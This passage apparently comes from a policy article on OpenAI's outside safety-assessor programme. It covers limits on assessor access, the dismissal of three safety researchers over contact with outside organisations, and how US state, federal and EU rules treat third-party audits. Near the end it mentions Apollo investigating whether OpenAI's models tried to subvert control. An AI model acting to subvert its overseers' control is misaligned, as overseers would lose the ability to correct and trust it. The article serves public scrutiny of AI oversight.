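Trade secrecy is a better reason to limit what assessors publish than what they see, because an assessor can read a confidential training record and publish only the conclusion. It is an even weaker reason to keep vetted assessors from talking to employees about the system they are there to assess. A more practical objection is that researchers who answer an assessor's questions have less time for their own work. That might justify a short pilot, but hardly one too narrow in scope to answer the questions it was set up to study.

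### Three dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about a month and a half before it announced the programme. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

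Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny misconduct. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they answer several accusations in detail. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still writing at the time. The Associated Press reported that Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with METR.

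Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang still had access to an executive's email, granted for recruiting. She says she had asked IT to remove the access, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs to The Information.

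Both sides agree that there was contact with outsiders but disagree about whether the rules allowed it. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies in force last summer to settle that. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

Whoever is right, the dismissals affect the assessments, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an outsider will probably say less, even in an approved interview. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The November rules partly do this by listing approved employees and setting a procedure for confirming statements, but they allow much less than the close collaboration the letter defends. Korbak responded to the announcement by calling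 Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

### What governments require

OpenAI presents the four assessments as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for having auditors in place. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. On that date Transluce will still be partway through its six weeks, and Apollo's four months will run until at least March 2027. A company could therefore have auditors in place by the deadline before the public sees any findings.

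California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to let in outside assessors. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when they release a new frontier model, they must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that it had involved them very little. The law also protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to outside assessors, so an engineer who takes a concern to METR would need protection from another law or from the agreement between METR and the company.

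According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must make sure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. But the evaluators can run those tests through an API, without seeing how the company uses the models internally.

Illinois has gone further than California. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. Auditors therefore have a continuing role that doesn't depend on a chief executive's promise. But a compliance audit starts from what the law and the framework require. A company could pass one without anyone investigating whether its models had tried to subvert control, which is what Apollo set out to discover at OpenAI.
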